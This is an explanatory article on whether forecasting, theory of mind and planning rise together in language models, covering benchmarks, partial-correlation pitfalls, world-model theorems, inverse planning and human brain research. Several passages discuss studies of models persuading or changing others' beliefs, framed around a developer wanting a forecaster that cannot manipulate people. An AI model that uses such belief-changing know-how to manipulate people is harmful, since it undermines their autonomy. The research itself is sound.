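# Do forecasting, theory of mind and planning rise and fall together in AI systems, and why?

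## The three capabilities and what it means for them to co-vary

Researchers test forecasting, theory of mind and planning in artificial intelligence (AI) systems, mostly in large language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots. Forecasting means giving probabilities for events or quantities whose outcome nobody yet knows. Theory of mind means inferring others' beliefs, desires and intentions and using them to explain or predict behaviour. Planning means choosing a sequence of actions by working out how well its results would serve a goal.

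Forecasting, theory of mind and planning all seem to need a model of situations that are not in front of the system, such as next year's election, a room as somebody else remembers it, or a stack of blocks after five more moves. AI systems that are better at one may therefore also be better at the others. Two capabilities co-vary when their scores tend to be high or low together across a set of models. This could happen because the capabilities share a mechanism, because general ability raises every score, or because of how researchers build the tests. A developer who wants a good forecaster that cannot manipulate people needs to know which explanation is right, because it affects whether improving one ability also improves the other.

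### Forecasting and self-prediction

A typical forecasting item is "Will a Democrat win the 2028 US presidential election?", from *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024). This benchmark (a standard set of test items with a rule for scoring them) takes new questions from prediction markets and public data series. Other items follow a template, such as whether the monthly number of protests in Niger will rise by at least a tenth before a given date. For these, the forecaster gives eight probabilities, one for each of eight dates between seven days and ten years ahead. Nobody knows the answers when the models submit their forecasts, so the models cannot have seen them in training.

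The usual measure of forecasting accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), averaged over questions. A forecast of 0.7 scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. A forecaster who answers 0.5 every time scores 0.25. Lower scores are better, so anyone correlating them with ordinary test scores has to reverse the sign first. In ForecastBench, Karger and colleagues score forecasts on unresolved market questions by their squared distance from the crowd's forecast, so early scores partly measure agreement with the crowd.

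Self-prediction is a system's forecast of its own future behaviour, or of what will follow from its own actions. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) asked models for the probability that they would solve each of 1,140 programming tasks before they tried. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) asked models to predict a property of an answer they had not yet given, such as whether their next number in a sequence would be even or odd. Models that had not been trained on such questions did poorly. Training raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4o from 32.6% to 49.4% on new datasets.

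Self-prediction may also draw on information that is no use in forecasting elections. Binder and colleagues trained two models on the same record of how one of them behaved, and that model predicted its own behaviour better than the other did. Llama 70B, for instance, beat GPT-4o, the stronger model, by 17 points at predicting Llama's behaviour. The obvious explanation is that a model has some access to its own workings. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) offers another explanation, that a model predicts any model better the more similar the two are, and it is most similar to itself. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that privileged access is possible on certain tasks but neither universal nor reliable. Under either explanation, a good self-prediction score is weak evidence that a model can forecast elections or protests well.

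### Theory of mind: predicting behaviour and changing it

The classic test item is a false-belief story. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) describes a version in which Sally puts her sandwich on a table while Anne watches. Sally then leaves the room, and Anne moves the sandwich under the couch. The question is where Sally will look for it when she comes back. The right answer is the table, and a reader who attributes beliefs to Sally gets there by distinguishing where the sandwich is from where she thinks it is.

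Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* that the rule of thumb "people look for things where they last saw them" gives the same answer without any reference to beliefs. That rule may be enough for predicting what someone will do, but it isn't enough when the aim is to change what they do.

*Planning with Theory of Mind* (Ho, Saxe and Cushman, 2022) uses an example to show how predicting someone's behaviour differs from changing it. Harold wants lunch from a Lebanese food truck. He saw it in the north car park this morning, but it has since moved to the south one. His friend Grace can predict from habit alone that he will walk north. Suppose she wants him to find the truck, and that he uses the south door only when the truck is in the south car park. His use of that door predicts his destination very well, but urging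 him to use it wouldn't help, because he would just walk round to the north car park. Grace would do better to tell him to look out of the south window, because seeing the truck would change his belief about where it is. To work this out, she needs a causal model that predicts what would happen if she intervened, since correlations alone could lead her to suggest the door.

Planning can also make use of the structure of a causal model of the mind. *How to Change a Mind*, a study of adults and children, describes how making someone act requires instilling both the relevant belief and the relevant desire, while preventing a likely action requires removing only one of them. Planning theory of mind is the use of a model of someone's mental states to plan how to change those states or the resulting behaviour. It combines two of the three capabilities, theory of mind and planning, and a test of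 it can give different results from a story test. Moore and colleagues found that OpenAI's model o3 was no better than chance at persuading a rational bot when o3 first had to find out what the bot knew and wanted.

### Planning

A classical planning problem has a domain, an initial state and a goal. The domain lists the facts that can hold and the actions available, each with preconditions and effects. In one item that Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022), in *PlanBench*, print in full, a yellow block sits on an orange one and a red block on a blue one. The goal is to have the orange block on top of the red. The hand can hold one block at a time and can lift only a block with nothing on it. Four steps solve the problem:

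1. Unstack the yellow block from the orange one.
2. Put the yellow block down.
3. Pick up the orange block.
4. Stack it on the red block.

GPT-4 answered with six steps because it unnecessarily took the red block off the blue one. The answer still counted as correct, because a program checks only that every step is legal and that the last one reaches the goal. A stricter variant of the task also requires the most efficient plan.

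Ho and colleagues define planning as selecting an action by simulating the consequences of the alternatives, and contrast it with habit, which repeats whatever has worked before. Either can produce a valid plan. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested models on 360 new and much harder tasks, some with hundreds of blocks. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of them, and the best specialised planning program solved 234. On block problems, Gemini's reasoning often followed a well-known recipe of putting every block on the table and then building the goal from scratch. The researchers also replaced all meaningful names with random strings, which doesn't change a task's logic. Gemini's score then fell from 245 to 231, and GPT-5's fell from 205 to 152. Part of a planning score can therefore reflect familiarity with words, which would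 also help on a false-belief story.

### Four senses of "going together"

People who say that two capabilities go together may mean any of these things:

1. *Correlation across models.* Models that score high on one test tend to score high on the other.
2. *Correlation across items within one model.* The situations in which a model answers one kind of question well tend to be those in which it answers the other kind well.
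3. *Shared parts.* The same internal components do work for both, so that an ablation (switching off part of a network to see which abilities suffer) damages both.
4. *Transfer.* Training on one task improves performance on another that the developers did not train.

None of these implies the next. In an invented example, two models face the same hundred situations, each with one question about a character's belief and one forecast, scored as right or wrong. The weaker model gets 40 of each right and the stronger gets 80, so across models the scores rise together. But the stronger model might get both right in only 64 situations, which is 80% of 80%, the overlap expected by chance. In that case, whether it answered the belief question correctly doesn't help predict whether its forecast for the same situation was right.

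Scores can also correlate across items when the capabilities share no parts. A long or confusing text makes every question about it harder, so two separate mechanisms will fail on it together. Both will also do well on situations that resemble their training data. Ho and colleagues call statistical predictions and habits "siloed" because each handles its own problem and cannot solve the other's. Hu and colleagues warn about inferring a system's internal mechanisms from its behaviour. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever its camera registers a red dot. If the robot faced a mirror with a dot on its forehead, it would pass a standard test of self-recognition without recognising itself.

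Shared parts also don't guarantee that training on one task improves another. Any two tasks in written English share the components that process English, but a model that already reads well enough for the second task gains nothing on it from more reading practice on the first. Training may also change only the last steps before an answer, which are specific to one task, or it may adapt a shared component to one task at the expense of the other. Binder and colleagues found that models that had learned to predict their own answers did not improve on related tasks, such as coordinating with copies of themselves. This result leaves open whether the tasks share any parts.

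Two capabilities can also co-vary across tasks within a model without co-varying across models. In the study by Barkan and colleagues, most models tended to give higher probabilities of success to programming tasks they went on to solve than to tasks they failed, so self-prediction and success went together within those models. Yet newer and larger models were generally no better than others at telling the two kinds of task apart. Anthropic's Claude models were the exception, with a rising trend.

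### The general factor and the Epoch Capabilities Index

Correlation across models is the easiest of the four to measure, since it needs only published scores, but the hardest to interpret, because nearly all benchmark scores correlate with one another. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. If a single statistical dimension, called a general factor, accounts for most of the differences between models across many tests, a correlation between forecasting and theory of mind is unremarkable, because each would probably correlate about as well with scores on a chemistry exam.

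The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) turns this idea into a single score per model. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index combines results from 41 benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the approach behind it, which places models and benchmarks on the same numerical scale. Examiners use a similar method to compare pupils who sat different exams: a good mark in a hard exam counts for more than the same mark in an easy one. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula as

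expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and α its slope, which determines how sharply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. On ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles with a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21, a model with an ECI of 145 should score 48% and one with an ECI of 150 should score 72%. The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and every other model takes its place relative to those two.

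Epoch AI compares the index to an IQ test and notes that a highly specialised model may receive a low ECI despite being very good in its own field. A single number can also hide differences in strengths. Most people score almost perfectly on abstract puzzles and near chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the reverse, and no single ranking can fit both patterns. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses four skill dimensions for that reason. Even where one dimension fits the scores well, it only summarises them and does not identify anything inside the models that causes them.

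### Partial correlation

What researchers want to know is whether two capabilities correlate more than general capability would lead one to expect. Partial correlation is the usual tool. It is the correlation left between two scores after a third is held constant: one subtracts from each score the part that the third predicts and correlates the remainders. With x for forecasting, y for theory of mind and z for general capability, the formula is

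r(xy.z) = (r(xy) − r(xz)r(yz)) / sqrt((1 − r(xz)^2)(1 − r(yz)^2))

The product r(xz)r(yz) is the correlation that x and y would have if z were their only link. The denominator rescales the result because x and y vary less once the variation explained by z is removed.

Two invented cases show how much the partial correlation depends on the third variable, general capability. In the first, forecasting and theory of mind correlate at 0.72, and each correlates at 0.85 with general capability. The product of the last two correlations is 0.7225, so the formula gives −0.0025 / 0.2775, or about −0.01, which is almost no correlation. In the second, all three correlations are 0.80. The product is 0.64, and the formula gives 0.16 / 0.36, or about 0.44. The raw correlations between forecasting and theory of mind, 0.72 and 0.80, are similar, so reporting only those would hide the difference.

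The partial correlation depends on how accurately general capability is measured. Suppose general capability correlates at 0.90 with each of two scores and fully explains the 0.81 correlation between them. The true partial correlation is then zero. But if a fifth of the variation in the capability measure is random error, both correlations with it drop to about 0.80, and the calculated partial correlation rises to 0.46. Including the tests in the capability index biases the result downward. For example, if general capability is measured as the simple average of ten unrelated tests, any two of them will show a partial correlation of about −0.11, because when the average is held fixed, a higher score on one test requires lower scores on others. Researchers who control for the ECI should therefore check whether it includes the tests they are studying.

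Even if the measurement is sound, a remainder of 0.44 might come from either a shared mechanism or a shared test format, such as short stories with multiple-choice answers. A remainder of zero does not rule out a shared mechanism. The three capabilities might all draw on a world model, an internal representation that a system can use to predict how events or actions will change a situation. If a better world model raises scores on nearly every benchmark, the general factor partly reflects the quality of that model, and holding the factor constant removes the effect the researcher was looking for.

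### Other statistical traps

Two scores can correlate across models just because both rise with release date. In tests by Corrêa and colleagues, GPT-3.5 solved none of the 360 planning tasks, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-5 solved 205. Any other score that rose from each of these models to the next will correlate with those results. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering a wide range of release dates tend to correlate highly with each other for this reason, and cites a benchmark whose models range from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Later models also had more opportunity to train on popular test items, so two scores can rise together without any gain in the underlying capabilities. Comparing only models of similar age reduces the problem, but leaves fewer models to compare and smaller differences between them.

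Noise has the opposite effect, hiding correlations that exist. The reliability of a test is the correlation between its scores and those from an equivalent repeat. If two capabilities truly correlate at 0.80 and their tests have reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.7, the expected correlation between the scores is 0.80 × sqrt(0.6 × 0.7), or about 0.52. Forecasting tests are especially noisy because chance affects every score. Someone who correctly gives an event a probability of 0.7 will still receive a squared-error penalty of 0.49 three times in ten. A weak correlation between forecasting and another capability may therefore be due more to having too few questions than to the models themselves.

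A test that is too easy or too hard has a similar effect. By the ECI formula, moving from 145 to 150 on the index raises the expected ARC-AGI score by about 24 percentage points, but moving from 165 to 170 raises it by only one, from about 98% to 99%. A one-point difference is too small to distinguish from noise. In Spanner, one of the planning domains of Corrêa and colleagues, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro each solved all 45 tasks. Identical scores cannot correlate with any other measure across the three models, however much the models differ in planning ability.

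Small samples leave most correlations uncertain. With 28 models, a correlation of 0.42 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.06 to 0.69, so the data are about as consistent with a negligible link as with a strong one. That calculation treats the models as independent, which they seldom are. Developers release several sizes and successive versions of one system, which share much of their training and tend to be good and bad at the same things. If the 28 models were seven families of four near-copies, the sample would carry about as much information as seven models, and the interval would widen to about −0.49 to 0.89.

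## Theoretical reasons to expect a link, or none

A correlation between two scores across a few dozen models is compatible with several causes. The causes differ in what they imply for other kinds of evidence, such as what happens when a researcher damages part of a model or trains it on one task. There are five main candidates:

- *General ability.* Larger models, more data and better post-training (the training that follows a model's first pass over huge amounts of text) raise scores on nearly everything.
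- *A shared world model.* One internal model of how situations change serves all three capabilities.
- *Inverse planning.* A system infers what someone wants or believes by asking which goals and beliefs would make their actions a good plan, so theory of mind depends on planning.
- *Overlapping test demands.* The tests happen to require the same humbler skill, such as tracking objects through a story.
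- *Separate skills.* The capabilities have little in common, but developers improve them in the same years.

More than one of these may be true. For instance, a good world model might be a large part of general ability.

### General ability

A language model answers every question with the same network, and most of what it learns in training isn't specific to any test. A larger network trained on more text should know more facts, follow longer passages and make fewer mistakes. All of that helps with a false-belief story, a block-stacking problem or a question about protests in Niger. Post-training that teaches a model to reason at length before answering should also help with all three. This explanation doesn't require a mechanism specific to these three abilities, and it fits the high correlations that Epoch AI found between benchmarks.

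"General ability" is only a name for the pattern until someone says what the ability consists of. A developer can use it to predict that a bigger model will do better on all three tests, but not to predict how training a model of fixed size only on forecasting questions will affect its theory of mind.

*On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (Juliani, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2022) suggests what general ability might consist of. They define intelligence as learning new skills quickly from little experience, and they expect artificial agents to have more of it if they can imagine themselves in past or future situations. This resembles the self-projection hypothesis about people, but it is a proposal for building such agents, not evidence that existing models work this way.

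### A shared world model

A system that can predict how a situation will develop could use that ability in three ways. To make a forecast, it could run its model forward from the present many times and count how often the event happens. If protests rise by a tenth in 300 of 1,000 runs, the forecast is 0.3. To plan, it could run the model once for each sequence of actions it is considering and pick the one with the best result. To predict what Sally will do, it could start the model from the situation as Sally last saw it, with the sandwich still on the table.

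Researchers have long disputed whether capable agents need such a model at all. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour can arise from simply reacting to it. The best argument against that view is a theorem by Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*. It states that any agent able to reach a sufficiently varied set of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. The theorem rests on these assumptions:

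- *The environment* has a finite number of states and at least two actions. The chance of each next state depends only on the current state and the action, and these chances never change. The agent can get from any state to any other, and it sees the whole state.
- *The goals* are sequences of sub-goals, such as reaching the kitchen and then switching on the light, or choices between sequences. The depth of a goal, n, is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.
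- *The agent* always acts the same way given the same history and goal. For every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible, where δ is its failure rate. If δ is 0.1 and the best possible chance is 0.8, the agent must succeed at least 72% of the time.

The proof shows how an outsider could recover the model just by watching what the agent chooses. Suppose a robot pushes a stiff door that opens with probability 0.7, and the outsider wants to find that number. The outsider gives the robot a goal it can reach in two ways. The robot can press a red button and then have the door open more than k times in ten pushes, or press a blue button and then have the door open k times or fewer. When k is 6, red has a 65% chance of success and blue 35%. When k is 7, red has 38% and blue 62%. A robot that always makes the better choice therefore presses red for every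 k up to 6 and blue from 7 onwards. From this switch, the outsider can infer that the door opens about seven times in ten. Repeating the procedure for other states and actions gives a model of the whole environment.

A less than perfect agent may switch in slightly the wrong place, so the recovered probability has an error. Richens and colleagues prove that the error is at most

sqrt(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

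where P is the true probability. With P at 0.5 and δ at 0.1, the limit is 0.24 for goals of depth 11 and 0.07 for goals of depth 101. Even an agent with a failure rate of 0.9 must have a model accurate to 0.07 if it achieves that rate on goals of depth 1,001. Long goals reveal a lot about the environment because success depends on how often the same step works over many repetitions. By contrast, a second theorem in the paper shows that an agent concerned only with what happens immediately after its first action needs no such model.

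The assumptions are strict, but the result seems to hold even when some of them are violated. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the condition on δ. The average error of the recovered model still fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and to environments they only partly observe.

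Other results limit what the theorem implies about real agents. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that if an agent chooses each action from the current state and goal alone and is not optimal, its failure rate will exceed any fixed limit once goals are deep enough. The agent's model is guaranteed to be accurate only about particular steps at which the agent does well. Success on a web task often depends on a single step such as logging in, and an agent may model that step correctly while being wrong about much of the rest. A good planner may therefore have an accurate model of only some parts of its environment.

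### Why the theorem does not cover news events or other minds

The model that the theorem requires gives the probability of the next state after one of the agent's own actions, in the environment where it reaches its goals. An agent that reliably solves block problems must have a model of blocks. If the state also included the news, the theorem would require a model of the news only for an agent that reliably reached goals that depend on the news, and a score on block problems doesn't show that an agent can do this.

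Real news also breaks the theorem's assumptions. The 2028 US presidential election will happen only once, so a forecaster cannot return to the same starting point and try again. The chances shift during the campaign, and much of what will decide the result cannot be observed. Even in environments that meet every assumption, the error limit can be too loose for rare events. If an event has a true probability of 0.01, δ is 0.1 and goals have depth 101, the limit is about 0.015. A forecaster has to distinguish 1% from zero, but an agent could treat the event as impossible and still be within that limit.

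The theorem's assumptions also fail for other minds, because the proof by Richens and colleagues requires the agent to see the whole state, and nobody can see a belief. Cifuentes's extension does not solve this. It still defines goals by the true state of the world, so an agent may reach a goal without knowing that it has. If goals were defined only by what the agent can observe, an agent could be optimal without knowing how the hidden part of the world works.

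People also learn and change their minds, so the same action can have different results at different times. A paper in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that in world models built for a single agent, simple prediction treats the changes other agents cause as noise. It proposes adding an explicit model of those agents. According to *MetaMind* (2026), nobody had yet used explicit theory-of-mind inference inside a world model for planning, as far as its researchers knew.

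A model can predict someone's behaviour without representing their beliefs when that behaviour is perfectly regular. Grace, for instance, could predict from Harold's habits alone that he would walk north.

Richens and colleagues list social cognition among the abilities a world model can support, and suggest that such abilities could emerge from simple goal-directed behaviour. That may be right, but their proof uses an environment with a single agent. They also note that the proof shows only that the agent's behaviour encodes a model, and leaves open whether the agent uses that model to plan.

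The weakest step in the shared-model explanation is therefore the inference that, because good planners have a model of their environment, the same model produces their forecasts and their theory of mind. This step is easy to miss because "world model" has several meanings, and evidence for a world model in one sense can look like evidence for one in another. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls the term's meaning "surprisingly ambiguous" and lists uses that range from learned simulators to models that generate video.

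### Inverse planning

Inverse planning gives a more specific reason why theory of mind might depend on planning. A planner uses a model of the world to work out what to do to reach a goal. An observer with a model of the world can reverse this calculation to work out somebody's goal from what they did. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) turned this idea into a mathematical model of how people infer each other's goals.

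Suppose a woman walks past the near café, and an observer wants to know whether she is heading for that café or the far one. Beforehand both goals seem equally likely, so each has a prior probability of 0.5. The observer also needs likelihoods, which are the probabilities that she would walk past given each goal. A good model of how people plan gives 0.9 if she wants the far café and 0.1 if she wants the near one, since she would then have to turn back. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by its likelihood and divides by the total:

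P(far café | walked past) = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.9

A poor model of planning gives likelihoods of 0.6 and 0.4. The same calculation then gives

P(far café | walked past) = (0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.6

Both observers saw the same thing and began with the same priors, so the difference in what they conclude about her goal comes entirely from how well they model planning. The observer with the poor model could catch up, but would need six independent observations of this kind to get above 0.9.

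Baker and colleagues calculate the likelihoods from the costs of the available actions. They assume that people usually take the cheapest route to their goal but sometimes don't. With two options, their rule comes to

P(action) = 1 / (1 + e^(−βd))

where d is how much cheaper the action is than the alternative, and β determines how consistently the person chooses the cheaper one. A value of 2.2 for βd gives 0.9, and a value of 0.4 gives 0.6. An observer with a poor model may have underestimated the cost of turning back, or assumed that people act almost at random.

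The inferred goal also improves forecasts of what the person will do next. Suppose the good model predicts that someone heading for the far café will turn left at the next corner with probability 0.9, and someone heading for the near one with probability 0.1. Weighting these by the probabilities it inferred for the two goals gives a forecast of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.82. The poor model uses 0.6 and 0.4 for both the goals and the turns, so its forecast is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.52. If she turns left, the good model's squared error is 0.03 and the poor model's is 0.23. Inverse planning can therefore link all three capabilities, but only for forecasts that depend on what particular people are trying to do.

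Experiments by Baker and colleagues show that people's judgements follow this pattern closely. In the first, 16 people watched a dot move through simple mazes towards one of three marked goals and rated how likely each goal was. Some mazes had a wall with a gap in it. When the dot went round the wall, people thought it less likely to be heading for a goal it could have reached faster through the gap. To conclude this, they had to consider a route the dot had not taken. Across 99 animations, people's ratings had a correlation of 0.97 with the predictions of a version of the model in which the dot occasionally changes its goal.

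But a much simpler rule, that the dot's goal is whatever it has just moved towards, reached 0.96. Most of the mazes did not distinguish between the two. Another experiment gives stronger evidence for inverse planning. In it, 23 people saw one or more complete paths and then predicted the route from a new starting point. A version of the model that allowed for stops along the way correlated with their predictions at 0.96, compared with 0.54 for the simple rule. A test of theory of mind that resembles the mazes where the simple rule works would reveal little about whether a system can plan.

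There are three reasons to doubt that being good at planning makes a system good at theory of mind. The most basic is that an observer may use one model of planning to understand other people and another to make its own plans. Baker and colleagues say their results are consistent with people either running their own planning process in reverse or applying a separate theory of how rational people act. If the theory is separate, planning and theory of mind can each improve without the other. For example, a chess program can look many moves ahead and have no way of working out that its opponent is losing on purpose.

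A good planner may also misread people who plan badly. If a tree hides the near café's sign, and four in ten people who want that café walk past it, then the correct likelihood of their walking past is 0.4. An observer who assumes efficient planning will use a lower number and be too confident that someone who walks past doesn't want the near café. Theory of mind depends on an accurate model of how people plan, including their mistakes, and practice on block problems does not obviously provide one.

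The third reason concerns beliefs. Baker and colleagues assumed that the dot could see the entire maze, so its beliefs always matched reality, and they left inferring beliefs to later work. False-belief tests use cases where beliefs and reality differ. Gurney and Marsella (2026) argue in *The Theory of Mind Utility* that inferring a belief mostly means reconstructing what someone saw and heard, in what order and from whom. Their example is a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". If Sam has seen only the label, she will believe that the bag contains chocolate. If a friend she trusts has also told her to ignore the label because the bag contains popcorn, she will believe the friend. Neither inference requires working backwards from Sam's actions. Gurney and Marsella treat planning as a separate process that uses the inferred belief afterwards. On that view, a system could do well on many story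 tests without being able to plan.

### Overlapping test demands

Keeping track of who knows what in the popcorn story is similar to keeping track of blocks. After "unstack the yellow block" and "put it down", a planner has to remember that the yellow block is on the table and the orange one is now clear. After Anne moves the sandwich, a reader has to remember where it was, where it is now and who was in the room. A model that loses track of changes in long sequences will fail both tests. If it gets better at tracking them, it will improve on both, even if it has learned nothing about goals or minds.

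Theory-of-mind scores change easily, which gives this explanation some support. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham, 2025) reviews earlier studies, and in some of them small changes to a story sharply reduced the number of correct answers. This suggests that the models had relied on shortcuts. Gurney and Marsella note that some models fail the popcorn story with the trusted friend because they give too much weight to the label. If such scores partly measure how well a model handles a familiar kind of text, they may correlate with scores on any other test that uses similar text.

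Overlapping demands explain links with forecasting less convincingly. A question about the next presidential election is a single sentence with no objects to follow. A forecaster may have to read news articles and keep dates in order, but that overlap is weaker than the one between a story and a block problem. Overlapping demands therefore do not easily explain any correlation between forecasting and the other two capabilities that remains after controlling for general capability.

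It is also hard to separate the demands of a test from the capability it is meant to measure. Object tracking, which means updating a record of where things are after each event, can be a demand of the test, but it is also part of what a world model does. If it explained the whole correlation between planning and theory of mind, the cause could be a flaw in the tests or a small shared mechanism. Using tests with different formats can help researchers decide between these explanations. If planning and theory of mind still correlate when one test uses a grid of moving figures and the other uses conversation, shared story-reading skills are unlikely to be the reason.

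### Separate skills that improve in the same years

Release dates alone can make unrelated skills correlate strongly. In a hypothetical example, scores on two tests rise by 20 points a year, and each model's scores also vary randomly, with a standard deviation of 10 points on each test, independently of the other. If the models' release dates are spread evenly over three years, the scores correlate at 0.75, but among models from a single year they correlate at only 0.25. The difference comes entirely from the range of dates. Since language models have improved at most things, release dates are a possible explanation for any correlation measured across several years of releases.

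Release timing is a weaker explanation for a link among models that come out together. Developers often release a small and a large version of a system on the same day. If the large version is better at forecasting, theory of mind and planning, timing cannot be the reason, though general ability can. An explanation based on timing must also say why each skill improved. Customers want systems that can complete long tasks, so developers have an obvious motive to train for planning. They have less reason to train on the false-belief stories used to test theory of mind. If scores on those stories rise anyway, either the test items are in the training data or the skills are less separate than the explanation assumes.

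### What each explanation predicts

All five explanations can produce a high raw correlation, so a high correlation alone does little to distinguish them. A partial correlation near zero suggests general ability or separate skills, though it does not rule out a shared world model. Ablation can then help to distinguish general ability from separate skills, if researchers also measure the damage to unrelated tasks. Otherwise they may disable something as basic as reading and conclude that forecasting and planning share a special mechanism. Training experiments should also measure unrelated tasks, because practice on any long task may teach a model to work more carefully on other tasks. The table's predictions are tendencies, and a real model may show a mixture of them.

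| Explanation | Raw correlation across models | Partial correlation, holding general capability constant | Ablation | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General ability | High for all three pairs, and about as high with unrelated tests | Near zero | Damage that lowers one score also lowers scores on many unrelated tests | Broad training raises all scores; narrow training on one capability does little for the others |
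| Shared world model | High for all three pairs | Positive for all three pairs, unless the capability index already reflects the quality of the world model | Damage to the parts that predict what happens next lowers all three scores more than unrelated ones | Training on one capability improves the other two if it improves the shared model |
| Inverse planning | High between planning and theory of mind; high with forecasting when outcomes depend on people's goals | Positive between planning and tests that infer goals from actions | Damage to planning lowers goal inference but may spare simple questions about beliefs | Training on planning improves goal inference, especially if the training covers how people really plan |
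| Overlapping test demands | High between tests with similar demands | Positive for similar tests, near zero once the formats differ | Damage to object tracking lowers story and planning scores but largely spares short forecasting questions | Practice at tracking objects helps on both kinds of test, even if it involves no goals or beliefs |
| Separate skills | High across several years of releases, low among models of the same age | Near zero, if the capability index rises with release date | Damage to one capability can spare the other two | None beyond general effects of practice |

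## Evidence from people and brains

The idea that one mechanism serves several of these capabilities comes from research on people. In *Self-projection and the brain*, Buckner and Carroll (2006) proposed that a single brain network lets people remember their past, imagine their future, take another person's point of view and possibly find their way around. They call the common process self-projection, a shift of perspective from the present to an imagined alternative. At the end of a picnic, for example, someone might recall the meal, picture clearing up, guess whether a friend will help, and work out where the nearest bin is. Each of these involves using past experience to imagine a scene other than the present one.

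These abilities only partly match the three AI capabilities. Taking another's point of view is theory of mind. Finding a new route involves planning, and people often imagine their future to plan. But imagining one's own future, which psychologists call episodic future thinking, is closer to self-prediction than to forecasting, and someone who does it well may still be unable to predict events such as elections.

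### The rival hypothesis: scene construction

Hassabis and Maguire (2007), in *Deconstructing episodic memory with construction*, pointed out that a similar brain network is active when people imagine fictitious experiences that have no explicit connection to themselves or to a particular time. Self-projection cannot easily explain this. They argued that the key process is scene construction, or putting together a coherent scene in the mind, such as a tropical beach with its sounds, smells and people.

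On Hassabis and Maguire's account, navigation might need only scene construction, and theory of mind only a separate system for thinking about the self, while remembering the past and imagining one's future would need both. If they are right, there is no particular reason to expect people who navigate well to be good at theory of mind. If self-projection is the common process, good navigators should also tend to be good at theory of mind. Hassabis and Maguire's hypothesis raises the possibility that a better model of physical situations would help an AI system plan but do little for its theory of mind.

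### What brain damage can separate

Buckner and Carroll describe patients with frontal lobe damage who follow established routines normally and can do well on intelligence tests, but cannot plan in unfamiliar situations. These patients move from one action to the next as if finishing each step were the goal, and often repeat an earlier action when the task requires a new one. This pattern resembles the contrast Ho and colleagues draw between planning and habit, and it suggests that people can lose much of their ability to plan while keeping what intelligence tests measure. But the frontal lobes do many things, and Buckner and Carroll acknowledge that it is hard to tell whether the patients fail because they cannot imagine alternatives.

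Some people with amnesia have trouble imagining their own future. A patient known as H.M., who became severely amnesic after surgery for epilepsy, made no predictions about his own life. When researchers pressed him for one, he either described something from the distant past or did not answer. Another amnesic patient, D.B., either said he did not know what he would be doing or made something up. But he could still talk about the future of the world, and mentioned the threat that industrial pollution would change the weather.

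D.B. seems to have lost something like self-prediction but kept some of the knowledge that forecasting requires. This evidence is weak, because naming a future problem is much easier than giving an accurate probability, and he may have been repeating something he learned before he became ill. Still, his case is a reason not to treat evidence about imagining one's own future as evidence about forecasting.

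*Time in mind* (Pendleton and Clayton, 2026) describes patients with semantic dementia, who lose much of their general knowledge but keep relatively good memories of recent events. When these patients imagine the future, their descriptions are fragmented and implausible. Imagining a birthday party takes general knowledge, such as that parties usually have guests and a cake, as well as memories of particular parties. Knowing how events usually go would also help with a false-belief story or a forecast, so it could link the capabilities without any special process for mentally leaving the present.

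### Brain imaging

Most of the support for self-projection comes from brain scans. Buckner and Carroll compared images of people remembering, imagining their future and doing theory-of-mind tasks, and the active areas looked very similar. But the theory-of-mind image came from a different study than the other two. Buckner and Carroll say that researchers would need to scan the same people on all the tasks to learn how much the areas overlap.

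*The Common Neural Basis of Autobiographical Memory, Prospection, Navigation, Theory of Mind*, by Spreng, Mar and Kim, is a meta-analysis, which statistically combines the results of many studies. Later researchers cite it as evidence that the four abilities in its title use common brain regions. Combining studies makes chance findings less likely, but it can't replace testing the same people on every task.

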